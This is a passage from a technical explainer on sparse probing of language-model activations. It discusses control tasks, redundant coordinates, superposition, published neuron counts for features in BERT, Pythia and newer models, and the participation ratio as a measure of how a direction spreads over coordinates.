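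Comparing rankings fairly requires using the same classifier for each. Antverg and Belinkov found that the linear classifier did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own when *k* was small, but worse when *k* was large. For small *k*, an exact search for the best set of *k* coordinates makes a ranking unnecessary, but the curve still depends on the classifier.

### Memorised words

A probe can also score well by learning which label goes with each word. If the activations identify the word "was" and the training data labelled it as past tense, the probe can classify it correctly even if the network doesn't represent tense. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this with a control task, which gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. "Dog" might always be labelled an adverb, for example. A probe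 can learn such labels only by memorising them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer can memorise far more.

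In Antverg and Belinkov's experiments, the Gaussian classifier was less selective than the linear one in every configuration once *k* was large enough. In most of the part-of-speech configurations, it was more accurate than the linear one even with bad rankings. Many parts of speech, such as pronouns and determiners, contain only a few words, which a classifier can easily memorise. The Gaussian classifier's high accuracy on part of speech is therefore weak evidence that it ranked the coordinates well.

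Memorisation is less of a danger at small *k*, because a binary linear probe on five coordinates has only five weights and a constant. As *k* grows, the probe can distinguish more words, so the last few points of accuracy may come from word identity. This would inflate the number of coordinates that the variable seems to need. Running the control task, including the selection step, at every *k* would show where this begins.

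*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to selectivity as a standard because it penalises memorisation. The paper argues that memorisation is part of knowing a language, since people have to learn words one by one. Testing the probe only on words absent from its training data also rules out memorisation. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) does this for a letter-counting task and argues that a control task is then unnecessary.

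High selectivity doesn't show that a probe reads the intended variable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, says high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the target property. But a probe for "politician" might actually detect political content of any kind. It would still do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so its selectivity would be high.

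### Information the model doesn't use

A network can carry information that has no effect on its output. To test which coordinates affect the output, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top *k* coordinates of each ranking, then ran the later layers on the altered activations to predict the word. They did this for English, Spanish and French, where software could analyse the grammar of the predicted words.

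A successful intervention would change only the attribute it targets, so the metric is the share of predictions with the correct lemma (dictionary form) but the wrong value of that attribute. If an intervention on tense changes "makes" to "made", the prediction counts. If it changes "makes" to "prepared", the prediction adds to the error rate but not to this metric.

Setting coordinates to zero had surprisingly little effect. In most configurations they could zero about 400 of the 768 coordinates in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without increasing the error rate. When errors did appear, the model mostly predicted common words or punctuation. A second method, which they call translation, moved each selected coordinate towards its average for another value of the attribute:

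$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha_i\,(q_{z',i} - q_{z,i})$$

Here $h_i$ is the coordinate, $q_{z,i}$ is its average for the current value $z$, and $q_{z',i}$ is its average for the new value $z'$. The multiplier $\alpha_i$ falls from 8 for the top-ranked coordinate to 0 for the last. For Spanish gender in layer 2, translating the 50 coordinates with the largest mean differences gave an error rate of 49%, and 37% of all predictions had the correct lemma but the wrong gender. Zeroing the same coordinates gave 1% and 0%, respectively.

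The table gives the share of predictions with the correct lemma but the wrong value in layer 2 of M-BERT, at the point where translating more coordinates stopped helping much. The number of coordinates translated is in parentheses.

| Attribute | Linear probe's weights | Gaussian greedy search | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| Spanish number | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
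| Spanish gender | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |

The Gaussian ranking was the best for reading attributes from small sets but the worst for changing them. The mean-difference ranking was the best for changing attributes, although it was usually behind the other two in the probing tests. In XLM-R, it was roughly level with the linear ranking, and the Gaussian ranking was again last. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a probe can read and the information the model uses overlap but are not the same.

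Their comparison probably favours the mean-difference ranking, though. Translation moves each coordinate in proportion to its difference in means, so for a two-valued attribute this ranking selects the coordinates that move furthest. Some of the ranking's advantage may come from changing the activations more.

More recent experiments also find that what a probe reads can differ from what the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) analysed a true/false probe on the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct using the latents of a sparse autoencoder. The latents most aligned with the probe overlapped only about 12% with those that most influenced the model's behaviour. Ablating (switching off) latents in both groups flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for latents that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones. In one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026),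 a probe on the final layer identified the correct answer to 73.9% of the questions that the model had answered wrongly.

An accuracy-versus-*k* curve can't show whether the model uses the information, because the curve is computed without the model's output. Ablation can show this, but if it has no effect, the model may not use the information or may use another copy that the ablation missed. *Refit the Probe* (2026) found that removing a probe's direction doesn't remove the information the probe had read, and recommends training a new probe on the ablated activations before interpreting the result. Erasing the whole subspace that linear probes could read showed that the models' performance depended on that subspace.

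### Redundant copies

Suppose a network copies the coordinate that carries the variable in encoding A, including its noise, to 99 other coordinates. A probe needs only one of the 100, so its accuracy is 97.7% at *k* = 1 and doesn't rise as *k* increases. The accuracy curve is the same as when a single coordinate carries the variable, even though the variable direction is now spread over 100.

The copies needn't be exact. If the noise in any two of them has a correlation of 0.9, one copy allows 97.7% accuracy and all 100 together allow only 98.2%. Combining copies helps more when their noise is independent, because averaging them reduces the noise more. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) gives an example with two coordinates, each with a mean of −1 for one class and 1 for the other, and a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Either coordinate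 alone allows 84.1% accuracy. Both together allow 92.1% if their noise is independent, but still only 84.1% if it is identical.

Language models' activations are highly redundant. Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, grouped coordinates by how strongly their activations correlated over about 44,000 tokens, then kept one random coordinate from each group. This removed 85% of BERT's coordinates and 92% of XLNet's without lowering average accuracy across their tasks. Many of the discarded coordinates were probably not close copies of those kept, since the grouping used for these figures allowed correlations as low as about 0.3.

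Redundancy makes it risky to treat the coordinates a sparse probe selects as the location of a variable. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) used an L1 probe to find neurons in Gemma 3 4B that predict whether an answer is hallucinated. The probe selected between 4 and 10 of 348,160 neurons on each of three question sets, 22 in total. Nineteen of the 22 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron the probe left out. When the researchers repeated the selection on resampled training data, the average overlap between pairs of selections was 0.45 to 0.69, where 1 means identical sets.

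However, coordinates can be selected consistently and still be redundant. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) trained probes to distinguish human from AI-written text, using 9,216 coordinates from 12 layers of BERT. For each of six text generators, 45 to 62 coordinates appeared in at least 80% of the selections. Probes on those coordinates alone scored 86.5% to 97.2%, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for dense probes. But replacing the selected coordinates with their averages hardly affected the dense probes' accuracy, so the remaining coordinates must have carried much of the same information.

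Iterative removal remedies this problem by repeatedly deleting the selected coordinates and selecting again from the rest until accuracy falls to chance. The table shows the effect of removing one coordinate from encoding A, from the version of A with 100 exact copies, and from encoding D.

| Encoding | Best single coordinate, before → after | Dense probe, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 97.7% → 50% | 97.7% → 50% |
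| A with 100 copies | 97.7% → 97.7% | 97.7% → 97.7% |
| D | 92.1% → about 57% | 97.7% → 92.1% |

For D, the dense probe stays accurate after the removal, but no remaining coordinate does well alone. This combination reveals the half of the squared shift that is spread over the other 767 coordinates. A typical coordinate among them has a shift of about 0.10 and allows only 52% accuracy. The 57% in the table is for the one with the largest shift, about 0.34.

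Iterative removal shows how many copies of a variable a probe can read, but the model may use only some of them. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) tested how the model uses six neurons that help it choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". The experiment switched off most other neurons in the same layers and tried all 64 subsets of the six. Several subsets preserved the model's prediction, so the neurons could partly replace one another, though they didn't contribute equally. In a case like this, ablating one neuron at a time would make each one seem unimportant.

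### Coordinates that only cancel noise

A sparse probe may select a coordinate that carries no information about the variable by itself, like R in the earlier example with P, Q and R. Suppose Q responds to past tense but also increases with sentence length, while R measures only sentence length. R belongs in the best pair because the probe can use it to correct Q for length, but calling R a tense coordinate would be a mistake.

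Better selection doesn't solve this problem, because R does improve the prediction. The curve doesn't show it either, since a coordinate that adds signal and one that removes noise can raise accuracy by the same amount. The simplest check is to report how well each selected coordinate alone predicts the variable.

This may also explain part of the difference between the rankings in Antverg and Belinkov's intervention test. Greedy search with a Gaussian probe can select coordinates like R because they improve the probe when combined with the coordinates already chosen. Translation would not change R, because its two class averages are equal, so R would look unused even if the model subtracts it from Q.

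### Superposition and composition

If one neuron predicts a variable poorly and three predict it well, the variable may be in superposition, with each neuron also responding to unrelated things, or it may be a combination of simpler variables. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a label for living female soccer players. A model may have one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer players, with no separate representation of the combination.

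Suppose that being alive, being female and playing soccer are independent properties, and that each applies to half of the people in the data. One person in eight is then a living female soccer player. A probe that predicts this label whenever the soccer neuron is active identifies all of them, but only a quarter of its positive predictions are correct, so its F1 is 0.40. Adding a neuron for a second property raises F1 to 0.67, and adding one for the third raises it to 1.

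The three neurons could instead all respond to the phrase "social security", with each also responding to its own set of unrelated phrases. If they switch on and off together in the same proportions as the living, female and soccer neurons, the curve is exactly the same, so no curve for this one label can distinguish superposition from composition.

Co-activation analysis, which checks whether neurons are active at the same time, can help distinguish superposition from one form of composition. The label "athlete" might be covered by separate neurons for soccer players, baseball players and so on. Usually only one of these would be active for any given athlete, whereas neurons that represent "athlete" in superposition would be active together. The analysis doesn't separate the two cases for a label like "living female soccer player", because separate neurons for "living", "female" and "soccer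 player" would also be active together.

Distinguishing those cases requires checking how each neuron responds to other inputs. The soccer neuron should respond to soccer players who are male or dead, and a one-neuron probe for "plays soccer" should find it. A neuron in superposition would respond to inputs with no common theme. Deciding what counts as a common theme takes judgement, and an unrelated input that activates the neuron may be too rare to appear in the sample.

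### Labels that are too coarse or too fine

The number of neurons a probe needs also depends on whether the label matches a category that the model represents. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, compares codes for coloured shapes. One code has a neuron for every pair of colour and shape, such as "red circle". Another has separate neurons for colours and shapes. With four colours and four shapes, a perfect probe needs the following numbers of neurons:

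| Code | Label "red" | Label "red circle" |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per colour–shape pair (16 neurons) | 4 | 1 |
| Separate colour and shape neurons (8 neurons) | 1 | 2 |

A researcher who probed only for "red" would call the first code more distributed, but one who probed only for "red circle" would conclude the opposite. A dense linear probe detects "red" perfectly in the first code even though, as Olah points out, it seems wrong to say that the code has a "red" feature.

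Precision and recall can suggest whether a label is too fine or too coarse. If the label is too fine, a neuron tends to have high recall and low precision, because it responds to every labelled example and to others. When Gurnee and colleagues probed Pythia 6.9B for passive verbs, they found a neuron that was active on all of them, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles. If the label is too coarse, recall is low and precision is high. For example, a neuron they found with the label "verb" responded to most verbs but not to passive ones.

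Superposition also produces high recall with low precision, so this pattern doesn't prove that the label is too fine. The scores depend on the negative examples in the dataset. In one test, a neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations in the full text. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen negative examples to affect the score. Adding near misses such as section headings to the negative examples gives a better test of what the neuron represents.

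## How few coordinates have sufficed in language models?

Published counts range from one coordinate to about a thousand. A single neuron in one of the Pythia models responds to French text, while a probe for false statements in the same family of models needed about 1,024 neurons to reach 90% accuracy. The counts vary partly because the variables differ, and partly because researchers have probed different kinds of vector, with different probes and different standards for what counts as enough.

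### Grammar in word vectors and in BERT

In 2020, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues measured grammatical attributes in 36 languages. They used vectors from FastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, and from the last layer of multilingual BERT, where a word's vector depends on the sentence it appears in. For every attribute in every language, they fitted the Gaussian probe described earlier and greedily selected 50 coordinates. They left out any value, such as the Spanish future tense, that appeared on fewer than 100 different words.

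With two coordinates, fastText's normalised mutual information averaged 0.306 over all languages and attributes, about twice BERT's. With 50 coordinates, the gap between the models narrowed from about 0.15 to 0.053. Judging by where the curves flattened, most attributes needed roughly 10 coordinates in fastText and 35 of 768 in BERT. But two BERT coordinates were enough to separate most English past-tense verbs from present-tense ones, and in the Indic languages BERT was more concentrated than fastText even at two coordinates.

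FastText's lead is probably smaller than it looks from the counts of 10 and 35 coordinates, because its vectors have only 300 coordinates. For a random direction, the share of the squared shift that a probe captures depends on the fraction of coordinates it can use. Ten of 300 is about the same fraction as 26 of 768, so the difference in width alone could explain much of the gap.

It is harder to say whether 35 is a small number. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found little or no gain in accuracy between the best 50 coordinates and the full vector. In encoding C, the random direction, accuracy would rise from 88% to 97.7% over the same range, so BERT's encoding looks more concentrated than C. But their full-vector score came from the same Gaussian probe, which performs poorly with many coordinates. Stańczak and colleagues tested it on 29 combinations of language and attribute in multilingual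 BERT. On all 768 coordinates, a linear probe removed 78% of the uncertainty about an attribute on average, while the Gaussian probe's score was far below zero. The 2020 curves may therefore have flattened partly because the probe could not use the information in the additional coordinates.

The retrained probes of Stańczak and colleagues, mentioned earlier for sets of 50 random coordinates, covered other sizes too:

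| Random coordinates | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 36% |
| 100 | 52% |
| 250 | 70% |
| All 768 | 81% |

A random third of the vector's coordinates gives most of the full vector's performance, which suggests the information extends well beyond the best 35 coordinates. The spread also varies by language. For gender, the curves for Russian and Polish, which have three genders, climbed more slowly than those for Arabic and Portuguese, which have two.

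In the same study, the 30 most informative coordinates for grammatical number overlapped significantly across Arabic, English, Polish, Portuguese and Russian. Two random sets of 30 would share about one coordinate. The overlap could arise even if BERT has no set of "number coordinates". If number shifts the activations along the same direction in all five languages, that direction's largest entries will be on the same coordinates each time, even if the direction has no relation to the axes.

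### Compound words in the Pythia models

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues probed MLP neurons in seven models from EleutherAI's Pythia family, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12,288 to 524,288 neurons. Their probes covered more than 100 yes-or-no features in ten groups, including parts of speech, LaTeX formatting, programming languages and facts about named people. To get a full curve for each feature, they kept the 1,024 neurons per layer with the largest mean differences, then used adaptive thresholding to reduce *k* from 256 to 1.

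One group consisted of 21 compound words such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. The dataset for each compound contained 2,000 text snippets that ended with it, 4,000 that ended with its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 that ended with its second word after a different first word. The probe's inputs were the neuron activations at the last token. For every compound, many neurons could each separate the snippets ending with the compound from the others almost perfectly.

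On ordinary text, though, the same neurons were polysemantic, each responding to many unrelated things. One neuron in the 70-million-parameter model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Over 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations fell on a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". The probing data compared each compound only with similar phrases, so a count of one neuron means only that one neuron is enough to tell "social security" from "social media" or "national security".

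In Pythia 1B, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all respond to "social security". Each also responds to other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of the three separated the compound almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. For example, suppose each neuron has a value of 1 on "social security" and 1.5 on its own set of unrelated phrases. No single neuron can then pick out the compound. But if none of the unrelated phrases activates more than one of the neurons, the sum is 3 on the compound and only 1.5 on those phrases. Gurnee and colleagues interpret their result as superposition. As the last section explained, a sum of this kind is good but not conclusive evidence for that.

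The number of useful neurons may be larger than three. When Gurnee and colleagues plotted the probe's loss on compound words against *k*, the loss fell steadily up to a break point and then levelled off. The loss can keep falling after nearly all the classifications are correct, because it also decreases as the margin between positive and negative examples widens. A later layer that uses the feature would also benefit from a wider margin.

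### Single neurons for French and Go

The clearest one-neuron results concern context, such as the language of a passage. Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over a passage and trained probes to predict whether the passage was, for example, in French, in the programming language Go or from the US patent office. For each of these, they found a single neuron that predicted it well. They then recorded the neuron's value on every token to make sure that the French neuron, for instance, didn't respond only to French nouns. One neuron in Pythia 1B is active on the word "return" only in Go code, although many programming languages use that word.

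The neurons don't match the human categories exactly. The French neuron also responds to French names in text that isn't French, and many of the code neurons don't activate inside comments. Gurnee and colleagues also couldn't rule out that a neuron responds to something else too rare to appear in their samples.

They also set individual neurons to zero for every token and measured the change in the model's loss. The loss rose mostly on the relevant kind of text, which is evidence that the model uses these neurons. Removing one neuron raised the average loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model and by 0.2% in the largest, so the effect was 40 times smaller in a model with 43 times as many neurons. Two models are too few to establish a law, but the results suggest that a neuron in a large model can predict nearly perfectly whether text is French while contributing only a little to the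 model's processing of French.

The evidence was weaker for facts about people. Single neurons predicted a person's gender and occupation, and whether the person was alive, but ablating them had very little effect when the model was asked for those facts. Some were also mislabeled. The neurons that predicted different kinds of athlete responded to words about the sport in general, except for the ice hockey neuron, which seemed to respond to Canada.

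Two groups of features weren't sparse at all: the presence of particular prefixes and suffixes, and false statements. For false statements, the probe kept improving up to about 1,024 neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that this probe was picking up a general response to unexpected words rather than a representation of falsehood.

### Do larger models use fewer neurons per feature?

The Pythia models suit this question because they were all trained on the same text in the same order. For each model and feature, Gurnee and colleagues took the best layer's F1 at each *k*, then averaged over the features in a group. On average, larger models needed fewer neurons to reach a given F1.

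The average combines features that changed differently with scale. Representations of programming languages and facts about people became sparser in larger models, while those of parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. For some of the simplest features of the text, such as capitalisation, the smallest models seemed to have the sparsest representations.

One of two explanations Gurnee and colleagues offer is the quantization hypothesis, which says that models learn features roughly in order of how much each one reduces the training loss, and that larger models learn more of them. Even a small model would have learned parts of speech, so its neurons for them would be similar to a large model's. A person's occupation might get its own neuron only in a model large enough to learn that feature.

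The other explanation is neuron splitting, which has the opposite effect. A small model may have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one can have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and words capitalized for emphasis online. A probe for "all capitals" then needs several neurons instead of one.

Both explanations are plausible, but the data don't test them. Together they can account for a feature becoming sparser, becoming less sparse or staying the same. Testing them would require predicting which of these happens to each feature, perhaps from how often the feature appears in the training text.

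Part of the average trend may also arise because larger models have more neurons to choose from. The smallest model has 6 layers of 2,048 neurons, and the largest has 32 layers of 16,384. The best of half a million neurons will tend to match a given label better than the best of twelve thousand, even if neither model has a neuron dedicated to it. This can't explain why some features did not become sparser, but it makes the rise in sparsity for the others harder to interpret.

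### Why the two sets of counts are not comparable

It would be natural to conclude from these two studies that tense takes 35 coordinates and French takes one. But the studies differ in almost every respect that affects the count:

| | Torroba Hennigen and colleagues | Gurnee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors | FastText word vectors and BERT's last-layer output | MLP neurons in the best layer |
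| Elementwise nonlinearity | No | Yes |
| Coordinates per vector | 300 and 768 | 2,048 to 16,384 |
| Variables | Attributes with up to 32 values | Yes-or-no features |
| Probe | Gaussian, with curved boundaries | Linear |
| Score | Normalised mutual information | F1 |

The nonlinearity matters most, because it gives MLP neurons their privileged basis. It makes features that share a neuron interfere with each other, so giving important features their own neurons can lower the training loss. No such function acts on BERT's output vectors. FastText scores words by dot products, which don't change if all its vectors are rotated together. In both cases there is much less reason to expect a variable to align with a coordinate, which is why Gurnee and colleagues restricted their study to MLP neurons.

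The number of coordinates a variable's encoding occupies can differ between the MLP layer and the residual stream, even within a single model. When the Go neuron in Pythia 1B is active, it adds a multiple of its 2,048 output weights to the residual stream, and usually none of those weights is exactly zero. A variable encoded in one coordinate of the MLP layer can therefore be spread over all 2,048 coordinates of the residual stream immediately afterwards, although it still has only one direction.

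### One outlier coordinate and a task label

A few coordinates of a language model's output vectors often vary far more than the rest. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) define an outlier dimension as one whose variance is at least five times the average. To test how well the most variable coordinate predicts a label by itself, they fine-tuned eight small models on five two-way classification tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. They then replaced the classifier with a single threshold on that coordinate.

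| Model | Full model's average score | One coordinate | Average relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9 | 79.7 | 2.9% |
| ALBERT | 85.4 | 80.1 | 6.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 80.1 | 74.7 | 7.5% |
| Pythia-410M | 84.7 | 75.0 | 11.4% |
| Pythia-70M | 76.2 | 65.8 | 12.6% |
| BERT | 83.6 | 69.4 | 16.3% |
| DistilBERT | 80.5 | 63.9 | 19.1% |
| RoBERTa | 88.2 | 71.2 | 19.2% |

The loss varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Pythia-410M lost nothing on judging whether a sentence answers a question, where both scores were 91.4. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, it fell from 71.9 to 47.7, which is no better than guessing. A small loss can also reflect a low full score. Pythia-70M lost only 2% on the second task, but its full score was just 55.1.

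These coordinates exist before fine-tuning. GPT-2's three largest outliers were the same ones afterward, although their variance grew. The largest had an average variance of about 3,500, compared with about 5 for BERT's largest.

The result is better evidence that the label is encoded along one direction than that it sits in one coordinate. Rudman and colleagues also tried a threshold on every coordinate in turn, and many others worked too. On the question-answering task, a threshold on BERT's largest outlier coordinate lost 22.7% of the full model's score, but one on the fifth-largest lost only 0.6%. When many coordinates each do nearly as well as the whole vector, they probably carry copies of the same signal, as in the version of encoding A with 100 copies. Fine-tuning on a two-way task would tend to produce this, because the model has to separate its output vectors along one direction,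 and most coordinates have some component along it. The experiment is also weak evidence about models without fine-tuning, since Rudman and colleagues fine-tuned all eight.

### Hallucination neurons in newer models

Since 2025, several teams have counted the neurons needed to predict whether a model's answer is a hallucination, a fluent but false statement. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They measured each neuron's contribution to its layer's output as the model answered trivia questions, and trained an L1 probe on all neurons in all layers. For comparison, they trained probes on equal numbers of random neurons. They also tested the trivia probes on questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine.

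| Model | Neurons used per 100,000 | Trivia: selected | Trivia: random | Invented things: selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 76.9% | 62.0% | 71.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 35 | 78.4% | 61.7% | 91.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 43.1% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1 | 81.0% | 61.1% | 86.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 18 | 83.6% | 65.2% | 95.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 82.7% | 68.4% | 96.7% |

The selected neurons outperformed the random ones by 14 to 20 points on trivia. The probes also mostly transferred to invented things, except in Llama-3.1-8B, where accuracy fell below 50%. The number of neurons shows no clear trend with model size.

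The exact counts don't mean much, however. Ten per 100,000 is about 35 neurons in Gemma-3-4B, but Cavus and colleagues used much the same procedure on the same model, with stricter labels, and got sets of 4 to 10. Eight neurons predicted hallucinations on biomedical questions with an AUROC of 0.97, but on a set of web questions the probe kept four neurons and reached only 0.63. No neuron appeared in the sets for all three collections of questions. The stricter labels may have made the task easier. Cavus and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none, so a probe could do well by telling easy questions from hard ones.

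Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on medical questions and trained linear probes on the neurons of one layer at the last token of the prompt. They compared the *k* neurons that individually best separated the two classes with *k* random neurons, over a wide range of *k*.

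The selected neurons outperformed random ones mainly below about *k* = 50. By about *k* = 300, random neurons did just as well. The table gives AUROC with 500 random neurons and with the whole layer.

| Model | 500 random neurons | Whole layer |
|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.807 | 0.769 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.789 | 0.782 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.763 | 0.739 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.859 | 0.815 |

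In all four models, a probe on 500 random neurons scored higher than the dense probe on the whole layer. The whole layer can't contain less information than a part of it, so the dense probe was presumably overfitting. If so, its score is too low a standard for judging sparse probes, and a rule such as "the smallest *k* that comes within 1% of the dense probe" would undercount the neurons needed.

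Vankadaru and colleagues describe the signal as distributed and Gao and colleagues call it remarkably sparse, but their measurements are compatible. Both teams found that well-chosen neurons beat random ones when the set is small. Because the signal is redundant, a few dozen well-chosen neurons can give a useful prediction even if several hundred arbitrary ones predict as well or better. Counting how many neurons suffice doesn't show whether other neurons would also suffice, and only Vankadaru and colleagues tested large enough values of *k* to find out.

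### The residual stream of current models

There seem to be few published *k*-sparse probe results on the native residual-stream coordinates of current models. Most recent sparse probing uses learned dictionaries as coordinates instead, as in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) and *Shaped SAEs* (2026). Other work, including *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), looks for circuits of neurons.

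*Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) comes closest to giving a count, through an intervention. It looked for residual-stream coordinates that determine the output language of Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, with a method that needs only about 50 sentences. To find the coordinates for Japanese, for example, one version of the method averages the final layer's activations over Japanese sentences and over their English translations, then keeps the *K* coordinates whose averages differ most. The other version uses only Japanese text and compares the final layer with a middle layer. Both versions then overwrite those *K* coordinates in one layer with scaled Japanese averages while the model processes an English prompt.

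The score multiplies the rate at which the model switches language by the quality of the resulting translation. For Llama 2 7B, whose stream has 4,096 coordinates, the score was 13.6 with 50 coordinates, 14.9 with 100 and 15.8 with 400. Fifty coordinates, about 1% of the stream, gave 86% of the score with 400. This result is causal, but it doesn't measure how many coordinates encode the language. Overwriting a few large coordinates may be enough to make the model switch to Japanese even if thousands of others also differ between the languages.

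Some of the selected coordinates aren't specific to one language either. Chinese and Japanese shared 193 of their top 400, and French and Spanish shared 152, while about 39 would be expected by chance. Related languages share more, which suggests that some of these coordinates reflect language. But part of the overlap could come from coordinates that have large values in every language, particularly in the version that compares two layers, since such coordinates may change a lot between layers whatever the text.

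Extreme values like these are a practical problem for running the missing probes. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that inflection, such as tense and number, remains readable through all layers of modern language models, but it didn't measure how many coordinates are needed to read it. It also recorded activations as large as about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In a model like Qwen, ranking coordinates by raw mean difference, which ignores noise, could put one with extreme values first for almost any variable.

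## How do the participation ratio and kurtosis score the spread of one direction?

A *k*-sparse probe needs a search and a new classifier for every *k*. For a two-valued variable, it is quicker to estimate the variable direction and summarise in one number how evenly its squared length is spread over the coordinates. The participation ratio and kurtosis both do this, and they are the same measure on different scales. Neither accounts for noise, so neither predicts how accurate a probe would be.

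### The participation ratio

The coordinate participation ratio of a vector $v$ with $d$ coordinates is

$$\mathrm{PR}(v) = \frac{\left(\sum_{i} v_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_{i} v_i^4}.$$

If *m* entries equal *a* and the rest are zero, the numerator is (*ma*²)² and the denominator is *ma*⁴, so the ratio is *m*. The tense direction from the first section, (0, 2.0, 0, 0), scores 1, and its rotated version, (0, 1.41, 1.41, 0), scores 2. The score ranges from 1 to *d* and doesn't depend on the signs of the entries or the length of the vector.

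Small entries barely affect the score. The vector (0, 2, 0.2, 0) has two nonzero entries but a participation ratio of 1.02. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes the same property for the version computed from covariance eigenvalues, which counts directions instead of coordinates. When the entries are unequal, the score may not correspond to any particular set of coordinates. For example, (2, 1, 1, 0) has three nonzero entries and scores exactly 2.

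*Moments of the inverse participation ratio for the Laplacian* (Clark and Del Maestro, 2015) traces the participation ratio to physics research on vibrations in disordered materials, citing *Atomic vibrations in vitreous silica* (Bell and Dean, 1970). Bell and Dean found that vibrations in silica glass generally involve a smaller region than the wave-like vibrations of a perfect crystal. The participation ratio quantifies this by estimating what share of the atoms takes part in a vibration.

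Physicists also use the participation ratio for electrons, which disorder in a material can confine to a few atomic sites. *Anderson localization at large disorder* (Ujfalusi and Varga, 2012) uses the inverse participation ratio, the sum of the fourth powers of a unit vector's entries. For an electron spread evenly over *k* sites, this sum is 1/*k*, so its reciprocal, the participation ratio, gives the effective number of sites. One of the paper's models has only two sites. If the sites have equal energy, the electron occupies both equally and the effective number is 2. If their energies differ by twice the strength of the coupling between them, the effective number falls to 1.33, and it approaches 1 as the difference grows.

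Published values may not be comparable because the names aren't standard. Clark and Del Maestro divide the participation ratio by *d*, so a perfectly even vector scores 1 regardless of *d*. *A Class of Rényi-based Concentration Metrics for Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) uses the name for a different formula, the sum of the absolute entries divided by the vector's Euclidean length, which has a maximum of √*d*. An even vector with 768 coordinates could therefore have a "participation ratio" of 768, 1 or 27.7, depending on the definition.

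### The link to kurtosis

With its fourth and second moments taken about zero, the kurtosis of the entries of $v$ reduces to a simple function of the participation ratio:

$$\mathrm{kurtosis}(v) = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i v_i^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i v_i^2\right)^2} = d\,\frac{\sum_i v_i^4}{\left(\sum_i v_i^2\right)^2} = \frac{d}{\mathrm{PR}(v)}.$$

The participation ratio is a number of coordinates, and kurtosis is the layer's width divided by that number, so anyone who knows the width can convert one measure into the other. A participation ratio of 100 corresponds to a kurtosis of 7.7 in a layer of 768 coordinates and 41 in a layer of 4,096.

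The identity holds exactly only for kurtosis about zero. Statistical software usually subtracts the mean of the entries first, and many packages also subtract 3 from the result so that a Gaussian scores 0. Subtracting the mean makes little difference when positive and negative entries roughly balance. In encoding B, all 768 entries are the same, so subtracting the mean leaves only zeros and the kurtosis is undefined.

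### A random direction scores a third of the width

A random direction, which has no relation to the axes, has a participation ratio of about *d*/3 rather than *d*. Its entries behave like draws from a Gaussian, whose kurtosis is 3, and some are much larger than others. In a long random vector, the largest tenth of the entries holds about 44% of the squared length, and the smaller half holds only 7%.

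Clark and Del Maestro calculated the exact mean kurtosis about zero for random directions whose entries sum to zero. With *n* coordinates, it is 3 − 6/(*n* + 1). They also derived the variance. For *n* = 768, the mean is 2.99 and the standard deviation is 0.18, so roughly two thirds of random directions would have a participation ratio between 243 and 273. In a layer of this width, a direction with a participation ratio of 150 is clearly more concentrated than expected by chance.

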